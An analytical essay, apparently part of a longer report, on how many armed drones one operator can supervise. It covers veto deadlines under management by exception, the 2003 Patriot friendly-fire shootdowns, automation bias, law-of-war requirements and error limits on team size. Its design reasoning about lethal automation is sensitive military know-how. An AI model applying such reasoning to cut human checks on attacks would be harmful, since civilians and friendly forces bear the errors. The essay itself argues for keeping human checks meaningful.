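The reviewers link the rise in vehicles per operator, from four or five to between eight and 12, to the introduction of management by exception in navigation or mission decisions.

The highest figure doesn't show that operators have to give up approving attacks. The reviewers rated mission decisions in the Tomahawk study as requiring the operator's consent, so the extra automation was in navigation. The search munitions differ because their software was also supposed to detect targets and choose which munition would attack, which no munition in service could yet do.

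Automating either kind of decision raises fan-out. If the operator spends five of the hypothetical drone's 15 seconds choosing a route and ten judging a target, automating the route choice raises fan-out from five to seven. Automating the judgement instead raises it to 13, because it takes longer. A designer who looked only at fan-out would automate the judgement first.

The comparison can't show how much each change contributes. It relies on simulators and on automation levels assigned afterwards, and it covers very different tasks. An air traffic controller's aircraft, for example, have pilots aboard. Cummings and colleagues say they don't claim a maximum for any level of automation.

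They also report that the studies generally lacked performance measures. Instead, experts watched the operators and judged whether they were doing acceptably. The table therefore shows how many vehicles people appeared to handle, but not how many of their decisions were right.

### Missed veto deadlines

If an overloaded operator doesn't answer a proposal in time, the target may escape under management by consent, but the attack goes ahead under management by exception. The queue formula can estimate how often the operator would answer too late. Suppose each drone gives the operator 30 seconds to veto, as in Cummings and Mitchell, and that NT and IT again vary at random around averages of 60 and 15 seconds. The operator works through the proposals in order and still examines expired ones, which delays the others.

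| Drones | Actions that proceed before the operator starts looking | Actions that proceed before the check is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 14% |
| 2 | 3% | 19% |
| 3 | 7% | 26% |
| 4 | 14% | 35% |
| 5 | 24% | 45% |
| 6 | 36% | 57% |

With five drones, the number the original equation allows, nearly half of the actions go ahead before the operator has finished checking them. Even with one drone, about one check in seven takes longer than 30 seconds. The figures in the last column include those in the middle column.

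If the drones needed the operator's consent to attack, the delays would be the same. The operator of five drones would still answer 45% of proposals after more than 30 seconds, and some of the targets would be gone by then, but no drone would attack without an answer.

Extending the veto window to 60 seconds lowers the figures for five drones to 7% and 16%, but it also gives each target longer to leave. The display could also delete expired proposals so that the operator reaches more of the others in time. But then nobody would look at the deleted ones, and a mistaken attack might go unnoticed.

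Bunched alerts are much worse. If ten drones propose attacks at once and each proposal takes 20 seconds to check, the operator finishes one check inside the 30-second window and is halfway through another when it closes. The other eight drones attack before the operator has looked at their pictures. The operator could veto all ten immediately, but that would also cancel the attacks on good targets.

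A veto also has to reach the drone. If jamming cuts the link during the window, the attack goes ahead whatever the operator decides, unless the drone treats a lost link as a veto.

None of this lowers fan-out if the calculation counts only the time an operator spends. A proposal that expires unseen takes none of that time, so the more proposals the operator misses, the more drones the operator appears able to handle. This is a reason for caution about the exception display in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, which lost the least predicted capacity to waiting (36%).

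### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An operator can also have enough time and still accept a wrong answer from the software. The accounts of how Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq involve more than an operator failing to use a veto.

The 15-second veto in the 2007 review doesn't match the British account of the Tornado's loss. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and launched the missile themselves. Their screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The aircraft didn't answer the electronic query that identifies friendly forces, probably because its transponder had lost power. If the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

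The F/A-18 shootdown was a different kind of failure. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with long experience of the Patriot system, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby to give commanders a second look before firing, but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then created a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them, and the first available one fired automatically. The missile searched for a target that didn't exist and found the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

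The commanders had therefore added a human check, and an officer removed it without realising. A fan-out calculation would count that order as a quick, successful interaction.

Both crews had learned to rely on the computer. Defense Science Board (2005), a summary report by a committee that advises the US defence secretary, describes the operating procedure as largely automatic and says operators were trained to trust the software. This procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot engaged nine in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control.

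Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the operators' trust to decisions others had made years earlier. Designers had automated tasks without working out what was left for people to do. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misidentified aircraft, but this information didn't reach the training courses. Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley argues that the operators mostly did what the Army had taught them.

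For the Tornado, the Ministry of Defence lists other causes besides over-reliance: overly broad criteria for identifying missiles, missing identification codes and poor communications with headquarters. A more sceptical crew would still have had little information with which to challenge the computer.

The crews may also have had little to do for most of their shifts. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Such a crew's utilisation would be very low when averaged over a day, which under a fan-out model would be a reason to give it more to supervise. If a drone team is kept small enough for its operator to handle the worst burst of work, the operator could have the same problem.

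### Approving proposals that are usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it, and management by consent doesn't prevent it. In Dunlap's 2006 work, which the 2007 review summarises, armed drones proposed targets and routes, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. Because the proposals were usually correct, operators got used to accepting them, and with more automation they destroyed more objects that weren't targets. Dunlap tested teams of four, six and eight drones, but the final design limited the team to four.

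An operator who approves every proposal without looking can still have a good record. If 19 out of 20 proposals are correct, that operator is right 95% of the time. Only decisions on the incorrect proposals show whether the operator is checking.

Ruff and colleagues' results favoured consent over exception, and operators also trusted the system more under consent. Trust fell as the team grew if the automation was unreliable, but improved when operators took an active part in planning and decisions. This suggests that operators check better when they do some of the work themselves, but that work takes time and lowers fan-out.

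In Cummings and Mitchell's small experiment, friendly targets were destroyed under management by exception, which is weak evidence in the same direction. Neither experiment shows that consent would work as well with 12 or 16 drones, when the operator has many more proposals to answer.

More recent research suggests that people's reasons for checking matter a lot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of software that explains its recommendations. It found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the studies that found bias used paid online volunteers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies without bias also used experts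 on suitable tasks. (The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so these counts are approximate.)

Operators of armed drones have training and a stake in the result, so they might check more carefully than online volunteers. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, gives reasons why officers could be more prone to automation bias. The speed of an automated battlefield could lead them to hand decisions to software even when they know it makes errors, and the average officer may not understand AI well enough to recognise its risks. The paper also considers algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

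The Patriot crews had expertise and a stake in the outcome too, at least compared with online volunteers, and believed a missile was coming towards them. The survey's results are therefore encouraging for a doctor who has time to think about a scan, but they may not apply to an operator who has 30 seconds and several other proposals waiting.

### Whether the software could judge better alone

Advocates of more automation could reply that a good detector may make fewer errors than a tired person, in which case asking for approval only slows it down. Patriot's record gives this view some support, since the Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who insisted on controlling each engagement, and that operators can trust automation too little as well as too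 much.

Whether the operator's approval still means anything depends on which errors matter. Suppose a detector proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrong. The table compares three ways of handling the proposals, using invented figures for how well people check them.

| Who decides | Wrong attacks | Correct targets refused |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 20 | 0 |
| Rested operator must consent | 4 | 49 |
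| Tired operator must consent | 16 | 98 |

The tired operator makes 114 errors and the detector only 20, so the detector is more accurate by that count. But under consent the operator can only refuse the detector's proposals, so can't add wrong attacks. Even when tired, the operator prevents four wrong attacks, but also causes 98 missed targets. That is about 25 missed targets for each wrong attack prevented, compared with about three for the rested operator. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the drones are attacking and who else is nearby.

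A low average error rate also isn't enough if friendly or civilian objects greatly outnumber targets. The board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If a system made one mistake per million observations, two million observations would still produce two mistakes on average.

Researchers would have to test a particular drone by giving the same images, with known contents, to the detector alone, to operators alone and to operators checking the detector. They would also have to repeat the test with different team sizes and late in a shift, and count wrong attacks separately from missed targets. The images should include decoys, friendly vehicles and unfamiliar scenes, because Hawley warns that software handles ambiguous cases badly. The operators' approval adds little if they make the same errors as the detector, but it could be valuable if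 they catch the detector's errors, even though they make more errors overall.

### What policy and law require

US policy doesn't set a maximum number of drones per operator. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation.

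Hawley's experience shows that such a requirement may achieve little by itself. He wrote in 2017 that Patriot and similar systems had operated for about 20 years under a rule requiring "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users considered the rule satisfied even if this meant little more than having someone at the controls. He argues that a crew without enough training makes a supposedly supervised system fully automatic in practice.

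How much judgement people should keep is also a current political dispute. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recounts a confrontation between US defence secretary Pete Hegseth and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons that could make fatal decisions.

The law of armed conflict doesn't set a ratio either. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions.

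What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available, which the commander partly controls by choosing how many drones to give each operator. If an operator could have checked a target properly with four drones but not with 12, a later investigation could question the commander's choice of team size.

### Adding accuracy to the model

The simplest way to stop careless checking from raising fan-out is to set a minimum checking time. If *c* is the shortest time in which a trained operator can judge a proposal well enough, the equation becomes:

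FO = 1 + NT / (the larger of IT and *c*)

With an NT of 60 seconds and a minimum of 15 seconds per proposal, an operator who spends only five seconds on each gets a fan-out of five instead of 13. An operator who needs 20 seconds gets a fan-out of four.

To choose the minimum, a designer has to know how accuracy improves with checking time. Suppose an operator who doesn't look approves every wrong proposal, and each five seconds of checking halves the share of wrong proposals that get through. The operator would then approve 50% of wrong proposals after five seconds of checking, 25% after ten and 12.5% after 15. The next table applies this invented curve to the hypothetical drone on a perfect schedule, with one proposal in 20 wrong.

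| Time per check | Fan-out | Proposals per hour | Wrong approvals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 13 | 720 | 18 |
| 10 s | 7 | 360 | 4.5 |
| 15 s | 5 | 240 | 1.5 |
| 20 s | 4 | 180 | 0.6 |
| 30 s | 3 | 120 | 0.1 |

Cutting the check from 15 seconds to five multiplies fan-out by 2.6 but wrong approvals by 12, because the operator lets through four times the share of wrong proposals and receives three times as many proposals.

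A commander could use an error limit to choose the team size. With a limit of one wrong approval per hour, the largest acceptable team in the table would have four drones. A limit on the percentage of wrong proposals approved would be less strict for large teams, because the number of wrong approvals could still grow with the number of proposals.

In practice, accuracy might stop improving with more viewing time. If a picture is too blurred to show whether a vehicle is friendly, another minute of looking won't help, and no team size will meet a strict error limit without better pictures. Accuracy could also fall during a long shift, so a minimum viewing time measured with rested operators would be too short for tired ones.

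Designers could measure the curve by mixing known wrong proposals into a simulated mission and recording how often operators refuse them. Operators shouldn't know which proposals are wrong, and wrong proposals should be as rare as they would be in service, since people may check more carefully when they expect errors. A display that blocks the approval button for 15 seconds would enforce the minimum time, but the operator might spend those seconds looking at another drone.

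Under management by exception, the model also needs a limit on missed deadlines, which are actions that proceed before the operator finishes checking them. With a 30-second window and a 20% limit, the hypothetical drones exceed the limit once there are three of them. The error limit and the deadline limit would both apply, and the stricter one would determine team size.
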